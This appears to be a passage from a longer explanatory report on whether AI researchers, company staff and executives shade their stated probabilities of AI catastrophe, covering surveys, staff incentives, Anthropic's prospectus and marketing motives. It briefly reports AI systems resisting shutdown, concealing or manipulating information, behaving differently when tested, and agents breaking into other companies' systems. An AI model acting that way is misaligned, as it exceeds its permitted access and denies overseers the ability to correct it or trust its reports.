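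In a follow-up, Alfour defined a lie as any communication, including an omission, that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepted that people can lie by accident or while being as honest as they know how. This definition covers much more than shading. Hinton's public 10–20% might count as a lie under it, however sincere his deference was. The definition is still useful to a listener deciding whom to rely on.

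### Pressure to sound more worried

The same social pressure can push figures up where most people are already worried. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote a post about some effective altruists' statement that it is hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but the chance is worryingly high and the world isn't prepared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, suspected people put it so mildly because of what they can say in polite company. Muehlhauser thought the mild wording had more to do with how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology. His own reasoning had led him to believe since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but he was less sure after giving weight to other people's views.

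Yudkowsky read the sentence as a polite understatement, but a commenter called titotal thought he had it backwards and read it as a polite exaggeration. Titotal wrote that effective altruists are under "massive social pressure" to take these arguments seriously, and that people who secretly think them nonsense may say exactly this sentence to be diplomatic. We can't tell from the wording alone which reading is right for a particular speaker.

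Someone else replied that both could be true, with sceptics toning down their doubts inside the movement and believers toning down their fears outside it. A commenter who said he leaned sceptical reported that other people mostly ignored his arguments, but that he hadn't felt massive pressure. Another reader thought the commenter's probability was close to the movement's median, which would give him less to hide than titotal had. In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo, under his own name, put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in a million. So at least one person with a very low figure was willing to state it there, though we can't count those who weren't.

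### What the surveys add

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered to bet against Bensinger's claim about what safety researchers believed, and Bensinger ran a survey. He asked roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). Their median answer was a 30% probability that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

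One commenter compared the results of Bensinger's survey with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public statements by staff at the same organisations. Bensinger's results ranked roughly fourth highest. We would expect this if people lower their figures when they have to sign them. But the commenter noticed that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity couldn't be the whole explanation.

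One of those three, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), was very similar to Bensinger's survey. Clarke and colleagues asked 135 researchers and received 75 answers. The median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, although the question also covered deliberate misuse and so should have produced a higher figure than Bensinger's. Fewer of the respondents worked at MIRI, but that explains only part of the gap, because Bensinger's median was still 26% when he left out MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation. Clarke and colleagues also offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents knew that he considered the risk high, and he acknowledged that some may have wanted to please him.

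Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suggested effective altruist funding may have influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions about existential risk. Their suspicion is about the questions, and doesn't show that anyone answered insincerely.

To measure whether people shade their figures up or down, a survey would have to ask the same people the same question under their names and again anonymously. Neither Bensinger nor Clarke and colleagues did this, so Carlsmith's critics and titotal both rely mainly on anecdote. The case for understatement has one particularly good anecdote, from a commenter on Bensinger's survey who admitted giving "uncharacteristically low" probabilities of transformative AI within ten years in two conversations with people who might be put off by high ones. The commenter noticed this only afterwards. The report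 is first-hand, but it concerns the technology's arrival, not a catastrophe.

### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Climate science allows a better test because some of its forecasts can now be checked against what happened. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated key changes more often than they had overestimated them. For example, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had been below 2. Brysse and her colleagues suggested that this was partly because scientific norms favour restraint and dispassion, which may lead scientists to demand more evidence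 for a dramatic result than for a mild one.

The evidence is mixed for other quantities. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. They found that 14 were consistent with observations after adjusting for the actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, so a general bias towards low forecasts seems unlikely. The IPCC has also overstated risks, most famously when its 2007 report said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A few cases can't show how often each kind of error happens, especially when researchers choose them with a thesis in mind.

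Even where the thesis holds, it concerns forecasts that fall short of events, whereas shading means stating a figure lower than one believes. The scientists who underestimated the rise in sea level may have believed every figure they published, as Bensinger's imagined effective altruist believes her 5% once she has talked herself down to it. The norms that Brysse and her co-authors blame are also those of scientists writing assessments together. Those norms might lower the figures an academic like Carlsmith states, but there is less reason to expect them to affect a campaigner or a chief executive.

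## How do jobs, shares and legal agreements affect what AI company staff say?

People who work at AI companies know the technology better than most others who give a probability of AI catastrophe, but they can also lose more by giving an unwelcome answer. Their employers pay them partly in shares, and some have signed agreements that limit what they may say after they leave. Even so, several of them spoke publicly in September 2026.

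### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In the same post, he complained that executives try to "sound sensible" in the press but are more fearful in private.

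Coxon made one claim about what insiders believe and another about how they talk. Two former colleagues publicly supported the first. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither gave an example of a colleague who sounds calmer in public.

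*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives some support to the second claim. The reporters had been talking for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them "increasingly spooked". But the article doesn't name these people, so readers can't compare what they told the reporters with what they say on the record.

Hubinger then wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is consistent with his 10% estimate, which covers ten years and mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Coxon drew the same distinction on CNN, saying that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

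Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill all humans, and "I" when he gave the number. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* merged the two statements, describing a warning that "his company believes" this could happen within a decade. Marks took more care to prevent this confusion. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) shows that he began by saying he was posting in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic.

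Anthropic did not immediately comment on Coxon's departure, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The AZB's *Anthropic Researcher Warns of Growing AI Safety Risks* adds that the company had not commented on its employees' posts either. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports that a spokesperson later replied that Anthropic had been open for years about the promise and dangers of AI, and pointed to the safeguards in its models. The spokesperson neither endorsed nor rejected Hubinger's figure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US rules restrict what a company may say before such a sale, which may be one reason it said so little.

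### Did Coxon have help with his publicity?

Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views, and he quickly gave interviews to large news outlets. Gizmodo called him an overnight sensation. The newsletter Obsolete noted that the success of his message had prompted conspiracy theories.

Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, then alleged that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on his media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and reviewed an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned. In an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News, Coxon had denied having outside help, answering "Not at all" to a question about third parties. He is not on the firm's public client list, and neither he nor the firm immediately replied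 to Pirate Wires. The publication did not dispute his claims about the danger of AI.

Even if the allegation is true, it says little about whether he meant what he wrote. Someone who sincerely thinks that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to want a large audience, and a 27-year-old researcher is unlikely to know how to book television interviews. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that Coxon is sincere, and thinks that 60% of sincere whistleblowers in his position would use a communications firm, compared with 80% of insincere ones. On learning that he used one, the listener's confidence should become

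(0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 75%

That is a drop of only five points. The choice of firm also reveals little, because DEY.'s clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction. Some planning was obvious from the first day anyway, because the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive alongside Coxon's post.

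The denial to Baier could be more damaging. If the firm was already helping him when he said "Not at all", his answer was false, unless he took the question narrowly, for instance as whether anyone had put him up to resigning. A false answer would make him a less reliable witness. That would matter most for his account of what particular executives told him in private, because the public has only his word for it. It would matter less for his claim that people at Anthropic sincerely fear extinction, which Hubinger and Marks confirmed under their own names.

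### Shares and exit agreements

AI companies usually give employees shares that vest, meaning employees own them only after staying for a certain time. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up those shares is also some evidence that he was sincere. He does still own shares in OpenAI, a company he criticised just as harshly.

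Shares probably give an employee more reason to say what her managers want to hear than to talk up her company, though people usually focus on the second motive. Her words probably affect the share price much less than they affect her own job. Suppose she has $2 million in unvested shares. If a frank interview lowered the company's value by 0.1%, she would lose $2,000. If it raised the chance that she would lose her job before the shares vested by 5 percentage points, her expected loss would be $100,000. Managers at one company might want her to give a low probability of catastrophe, while those at another might prefer a high one or none at all.

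OpenAI employees faced financial pressure over what they said even when their shares had vested, meaning they already owned them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed from revealing that it existed.

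Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that spring. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, so Kokotajlo kept his shares.

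A non-disparagement agreement can discourage a former employee from stating a p(doom), even though it doesn't directly forbid it. "I think there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone" criticises no particular company, but an interviewer will naturally ask why the figure is so high, and she can't reply that her old employer is cutting corners on safety. She may therefore find it easier to avoid the subject. Secrecy about the agreements made this worse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was quiet because she was content or because she had signed one.

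Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included them. He said that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They named human extinction among the possible consequences of losing control of AI systems, but gave no probability. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still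 worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only one still worked at a leading AI company, Google DeepMind.

Employees seem to have found it easier to speak by 2026. In July, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. They were also taking less of a risk, because their employers had begun to issue their own warnings. In August, more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, signed a letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence.

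Hubinger's figure was lower than one his chief executive had given. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Amodei was talking about a broader range of outcomes, including severe misuse and the destabilising of society. But Hubinger was hardly defying the company by saying "more than 10%" after its chief executive had said 25%. His more daring statement was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

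### Colleagues and the need to justify one's job

Employees also want their colleagues' respect, and what earns it differs between companies. Coxon told Wired that people at Anthropic talked of "endgame" and "crunch time", and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be decisive for humanity. At OpenAI, according to Coxon, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". An employee might therefore be reluctant to admit to a 1% estimate of the risk at Anthropic, or a 40% estimate at OpenAI.

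Marks's remark about senior staff is relevant because they generally own more shares, so if money made people less worried, we would expect them to be the calmest. But they may also know more than their juniors, or may have joined early because they were already worried. Marks didn't say how he knew, and he was describing how concerned people are, which may differ from what they tell reporters.

The need to justify one's own work can push an estimate up or down. Suppose a safety researcher believes that her work removes a twentieth of the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 40%, she is lowering it by 2 percentage points, which would make her job one of the most important in the world, but if it is 2%, she is lowering it by only 0.1 points. She therefore has a motive to believe the risk is high. A colleague who trains larger models and thinks his work adds a twentieth to the risk has a motive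 to believe it is low, because he would then be adding 0.1 points rather than 2.

The second researcher can also keep a high figure by changing his mind about what would happen without him. He may come to believe that the risk is 40% with his employer in the race and 45% without it, because a more reckless company would otherwise build superintelligence first. His work then seems to lower the risk, so he can state a high figure without embarrassment. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic, where he said people "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Marks said that developers carry on despite the danger because of a similar belief and commercial incentives.

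Outsiders have found the reasoning too convenient. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces a joint statement whose signatories complain that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". This complaint is about the company's conduct and doesn't show that anyone there misstates a probability. People who need to justify a job may, like Bensinger's imagined effective altruist, come to believe a probability that helps them justify it.

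### Altman's changing words

Altman has talked about the end of humanity for over a decade, in several roles and to very different audiences. He started in February 2015 with a post on his personal blog, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. The most recent entry below comes from the Wall Street Journal via Reporter.gr.

| When | Audience | What Altman said |
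|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | readers of his blog | superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| June 2015 | a technology conference | AI will "most likely" lead to the end of the world, but great companies will come first |
| January 2023 | an event for investors and start-ups | the bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| March 2023 | Lex Fridman's podcast | there is "some chance" that Yudkowsky is right that AI will kill everyone |
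| 16 May 2023 | a US Senate subcommittee, under oath | his worst fear is that the industry causes "significant harm to the world" |
| 30 May 2023 | the public, in a one-sentence statement with many other signatories | reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority |
| September 2026 | officials of the G20 countries | some things will go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people act fast |

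None of these statements includes a percentage, and they don't form a simple downward trend. In the blog post, "probably" describes AI's rank among threats, not the chance of extinction, and Altman added that he thought some other threats were more certain to happen. The conference remark implies a probability above one half if he meant it seriously, but it sounded at least partly like a joke.

The Senate hearing is the best evidence that Altman adjusts his words to the audience. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the sentence from the blog and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. The post was about machines wiping people out, but Altman didn't correct him and gave his views on jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what his worst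 fear was. Altman talked about significant harm to the world only after that, adding that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", and he still did not mention extinction.

Four months before the hearing he had said "lights out for all of us", and two weeks after it he signed the statement about extinction, so he very probably still believed in the danger when he testified. Nobody asked him for a probability, so he didn't give the senators a false one. But he accepted the milder reading that a senator offered him, and people who knew only the hearing would have underestimated how bad an outcome he had in mind.

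Owning shares doesn't explain this well, since Altman said at the same hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI. But he ran a company that Congress could regulate. He may also have thought senators would act sooner on familiar harms, or he may just have been answering the questions they asked.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of his correspondence with Altman public, so we can compare Altman's early public statements with something he wrote in private. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". This fits the blog post from three months before. However, Altman was trying to interest Musk in founding a laboratory, and Musk was already known for fearing AI, so Altman had a reason to please him even in a private email.

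Altman sounded alarmed again in 2026. VandeHei and Allen list him among the OpenAI leaders who said in early September that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase. He warned the G20 about cybersecurity, again a harm that officials already understand. But OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company two months earlier, so he had good reason to raise it with any audience.

Amodei says in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. Minval Politika's *Глава Anthropic* also quotes him, in Russian, as saying that the industry deceived people for too long by hiding that its technology carries risks. This is some evidence of deflation because he is an insider. But he was talking about companies that hid the existence of risks, not about anyone's probability, and the accusation also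 makes Anthropic look more honest than its rivals.

### Executives who decline to give a number

Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, will say only that the risk is "not zero". The company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave nearly the same answer on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025. He said that he has no p(doom) because a figure would imply a precision that isn't there, and that the risk is "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible.

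Saying that the risk is "not zero" may be an honest report of a vague belief. Someone who finds anything from 1% to 40% plausible will mislead people by saying 15%, especially if she runs a company and newspapers will quote the figure for years. But "not zero" is even less informative than "at least 10%", and it lets the speaker avoid headlines about a high figure and criticism for a low one.

One way to tell the difference is to check whether the speaker gives numbers for other uncertain events. In the same interview, Hassabis put the chance of AI that matches the full range of human abilities by about 2030 at 50%. Nobody can calculate that probability either, so a dislike of false precision can't be his whole reason for giving no figure for extinction. He could reply that decades of steady progress give him a basis for predicting the technology, whereas nothing comparable exists for extinction.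 That distinction is reasonable, but it would justify a wide range rather than no figure.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a prospectus describing its business and its risks before it sells shares to the American public. Investors can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. We might therefore expect Anthropic to have chosen its words more carefully in its prospectus than its executives do on television.

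*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) described a draft of the filing in late September. In the draft, Anthropic warned that its models could try to "resist shutdown" and to "conceal or manipulate information", and that they may be aware of being tested, which significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety. Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, compared with 48 pages on the business. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had used about 38 of 277 pages for risk factors.

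The public version followed some weeks later. It has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote in it that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the warning applies if developers don't build and run the systems with enough safeguards and oversight, and Anthropic often describes the harm from AI accidents as damage to its reputation, new regulation or other trouble for its business.

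The passages these reporters quote contain no percentage. The warning about existential risk is conditional, like Amodei's answer on CNN, and investors can't learn from it how likely the company thinks it is that safeguards will fall short. Hubinger had said much more bluntly in September that there was no plan yet.

Opinions differ on whether Anthropic played the danger up or down. Wang and Soni noted that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that existential risk appears only briefly and that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound normal. Both can be right, since the warning is extreme for a prospectus but milder than Amodei's 25% estimate.

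The law gives companies a reason to disclose a danger but not to estimate its probability. Investors sue when they lose money to an undisclosed risk, and almost never because a company warned them too much. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's use of the words "existential risks" is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because the company would have had reason to include them even if its leaders put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%.

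Stating a percentage could create legal problems. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in this kind of document can count as a false statement if the company doesn't really hold it. If Anthropic had written "we believe the probability is 10%", investors could have sued on the grounds that it didn't really believe this, using staff messages as evidence. The ruling comes close to banning companies from shading the probabilities they state in these documents. The easiest way to comply is to give no figure, especially for a company whose employees disagree. The legal risk may also have influenced Amodei, who stopped offering a single overall figure at about the time Anthropic was preparing the draft, though he said he did so because separating good and bad paths is more illuminating. There is no direct evidence that lawyers advised him.

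After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, according to a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The letter was about particular incidents and not the chance of extinction, but it is an example of a company giving an official account that was more reassuring than the company was later willing to defend.

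Musk was also less specific when he first sued OpenAI, in February 2024, than he has been in interviews. He has put his p(doom) at around 20%, but his complaint gave no percentage and called artificial general intelligence "perhaps the greatest existential threat we face today". A complaint is a lawyer's argument, not sworn testimony, and this one depended on the danger being serious, because Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its promise to protect the public from that danger.

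## Are high figures used to sell products, raise money or shape regulation?

Jacob Coxon complained that AI executives sound calmer in public than in private. Many outside critics suspect the opposite, that the industry exaggerates the danger because it benefits from talk of extinction. They say such talk advertises AI to customers and investors, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. They also say it brings campaign groups donations and attention, and frightens governments into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

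Critics often conflate the claims that a speaker benefits from a number, that the speaker doesn't believe it, and that it is wrong. A woman who sells smoke alarms benefits from telling a homeowner that his wiring has a 10% chance of catching fire this year. She may believe the figure and be right, or believe it and be mistaken. She may also think the chance is 1%, say 10% to make the sale, and turn out to be right by luck. She has the same motive in all three cases, but she misstates her belief only in the last.

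### The sales pitch

Serazio (2026), a communication professor, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". AI is extremely expensive to build, and developers can recover the money only if people use it in every part of their lives. He thinks people will do that only if AI seems extraordinarily capable. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he wrote. In his view, the warnings from Coxon and Dario Amodei help to sell AI whether they are "intentional or not", and he didn't accuse anyone of planning this.

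Serazio's own research doesn't fit this well. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements promote AI as a way to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. So when companies pay to reach ordinary customers, they present AI as helpful and rather homely. They are also paying people to repair its reputation. In *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight*, Digiday reported in January 2026 that Microsoft's AI division had hired a new marketing chief and Nvidia had hired its first. Digiday took this as a sign that AI has an image problem.

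Investors are a likelier audience for the pitch, because they care about what the technology might become. Suppose they see a 10% chance that a company's AI transforms the economy, making the company worth $5 trillion, and a 90% chance that it is merely useful, making it worth $0.5 trillion. They should value the company at

0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = $0.95 trillion

If a frightening warning persuades them to raise the 10% to 12%, the value rises to $1.04 trillion, a gain of $90 billion. But the warning may also lead governments to impose restrictions. If restrictions would halve the company's value, they would cost it $520 billion, so the warning would reduce the company's expected value if it raised the chance of restrictions by more than 90/520, or about 17 percentage points. The sales motive could therefore encourage or discourage such warnings, depending on how seriously governments take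 them.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the charge more bluntly in April 2026, in a column that The Straits Times ran as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*: "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Her main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and the only result she could see was more curiosity about the company. She compared this with Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected companies while it was preparing to sell shares. She also cited studies going back to the 1940s in which people found an argument more persuasive when the speaker admitted its weaknesses.

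None of this evidence is about a probability of extinction. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used to mass-produce fake text, and Anthropic worried that Mythos could be used for hacking. Olson thought that talk of existential risk had gone out of fashion by then, and that executives were talking about jobs and cyberattacks instead. She also admitted that she couldn't tell how much Anthropic was exaggerating about Mythos. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so there is now more evidence for warnings about AI and hacking than there was for the GPT-2 warning.

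Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) used the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. But he described Hubinger's post as "officially sanctioned", although Hubinger had said he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. The technology critic Marx likewise argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that disaster stories win press coverage and impress investors.

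### Would anyone choose this pitch?

The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, thinks the warnings make terrible advertising. He imagined a door-to-door salesman whose microwave paralyses its owners and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race, and said he would show the man out and call the FBI. He took the 2% from a remark Sam Altman made to the publisher Mathias Döpfner, and the 25% from Amodei. Altman and Amodei sell similar products to similar customers, so a wish to advertise AI can't easily explain why Amodei's figure is about twelve times Altman's.

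Some of the warnings also came before OpenAI had anything to sell. Altman published his blog post in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 2016, when the company had no commercial product, he told the New Yorker "I prep for survival" and listed an attack by AI among the disasters he had in mind. Those remarks could not have been aimed at customers, but they could have been aimed at others. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI, and a new laboratory needs donors and staff long before it needs customers.

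Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had less to gain than the executives. Both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, along with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (The New York Times, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. Hinton had left Google that month. *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) quoted Bengio, a university professor, as saying that week that "you could say I feel lost" about his life's work. Promoting that work seems an unlikely motive for the remark. Academics do benefit from attention and grants, but Hinton and Bengio already had the highest prize in their field. Their signatures show that people without an AI company's sales targets came to the same view, though they don't prove that the executives were sincere.

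Smith thinks the companies' real message is closer to "our version of our product is less likely to kill you". This is a more plausible sales motive, because it gives customers a reason to prefer one company to its rivals. In its prospectus, Anthropic similarly suggests that it is best placed to deal with the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing them, according to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

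A high figure for the whole industry would help this pitch, but the reported passages contain none, and thezvi thought that Anthropic played the danger down. The length of the warnings isn't much of a clue. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, the most among the technology companies compared in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no reason to warn of extinction, used 50,400.

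### Share prices and sales in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The following Monday was an unusually clear test of whether frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, and investors sold. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and the chip maker AMD down 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Intel lost 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 11%.

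The fall is weaker evidence against the marketing charge than it looks. Investors were reacting to a proposed slowdown, which would reduce chip sales, not to anyone's probability of extinction. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety, which was bad news for SoftBank. And the companies whose leaders gave the warnings mostly weren't the ones whose shares fell. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Musk's SpaceX did, and it was down 2.5% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, a smaller fall than the chip makers had.

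A fairer test would use the four days between Hubinger's post on 8 September and Amodei's essay, when the public had heard a figure but the industry's leaders had not yet called for a slowdown. Even then, chip makers' share prices would be weak evidence of what investors would pay for Anthropic.

Anthropic's sales figures are more relevant. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $4.8 billion for the first. Revenue grew by roughly 140% between those two quarters. Growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion and an Anthropic employee said publicly that AI might kill everyone.

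But that quarter had only about three weeks left when Hubinger wrote his post, and thezvi blames the slowdown on strong competition, customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models, and its rules about keeping customer data. The figures show no sign of a sales boom from the warnings, but nobody knows what Anthropic would have sold without them, so we can't tell whether they won or lost customers. A survey asking business customers why they switched supplier would be more useful than the totals.

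### Donations and attention

A campaign group depends on people who think its cause is urgent. If its director says on television that the chance of AI catastrophe is 50% rather than 5%, more viewers may donate, and more journalists will call her next time. In 2023 the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruist donors had given about half a billion dollars to an "AI existential risk" ecosystem.

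Her figure shows that a lot of money was available, but it weakens the idea that groups raise it by frightening the public. Much of the money came from a few very rich donors who had followed the arguments for years. In 2024 Politico reported that the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, had received more than $660 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin. He gave it in 2021, before most people had heard of p(doom). A group that relies on such gifts would gain more from impressing a few specialists than from alarming the public. The accusation that groups use fear to raise money is more plausible for those that rely on small donations, and one could test it by comparing their income in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026.

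Wanting donations also wouldn't be a reason to state the very highest figures. If a large gift reduced the *odds* of catastrophe by 1%, the probability p would fall by about 1% of p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

| Probability the donor accepts | Fall in probability from the gift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 |

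A donor who reasons like this would expect her money to achieve least if she gave it to a campaigner who says that doom is almost certain. Yet Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%, and Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Someone choosing a number purely to raise money would probably choose a much lower one. But real donors may not do this arithmetic, and extreme figures attract attention, which also helps to sell books.

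People who dismiss the danger want attention too. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accused journalists of repeating round numbers without asking for evidence, and said most companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage. His article appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign focused on AI's everyday harms, with a "Donate" button at the top of the page. The news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares on the danger of extinction one day and Marx's rebuttal the next, with an appeal for paid subscriptions, so its editors could gain from the argument whichever side readers believed.

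### Rules that keep competitors out

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules of their industry for their own benefit. Even a rule that imposes the same fixed cost on every company can benefit the largest ones. If a licence to train advanced models cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with less than seven hours of its revenue from the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with sales of $20 million couldn't pay. A ban on open models would help the largest companies even more, because those free models compete with their products.

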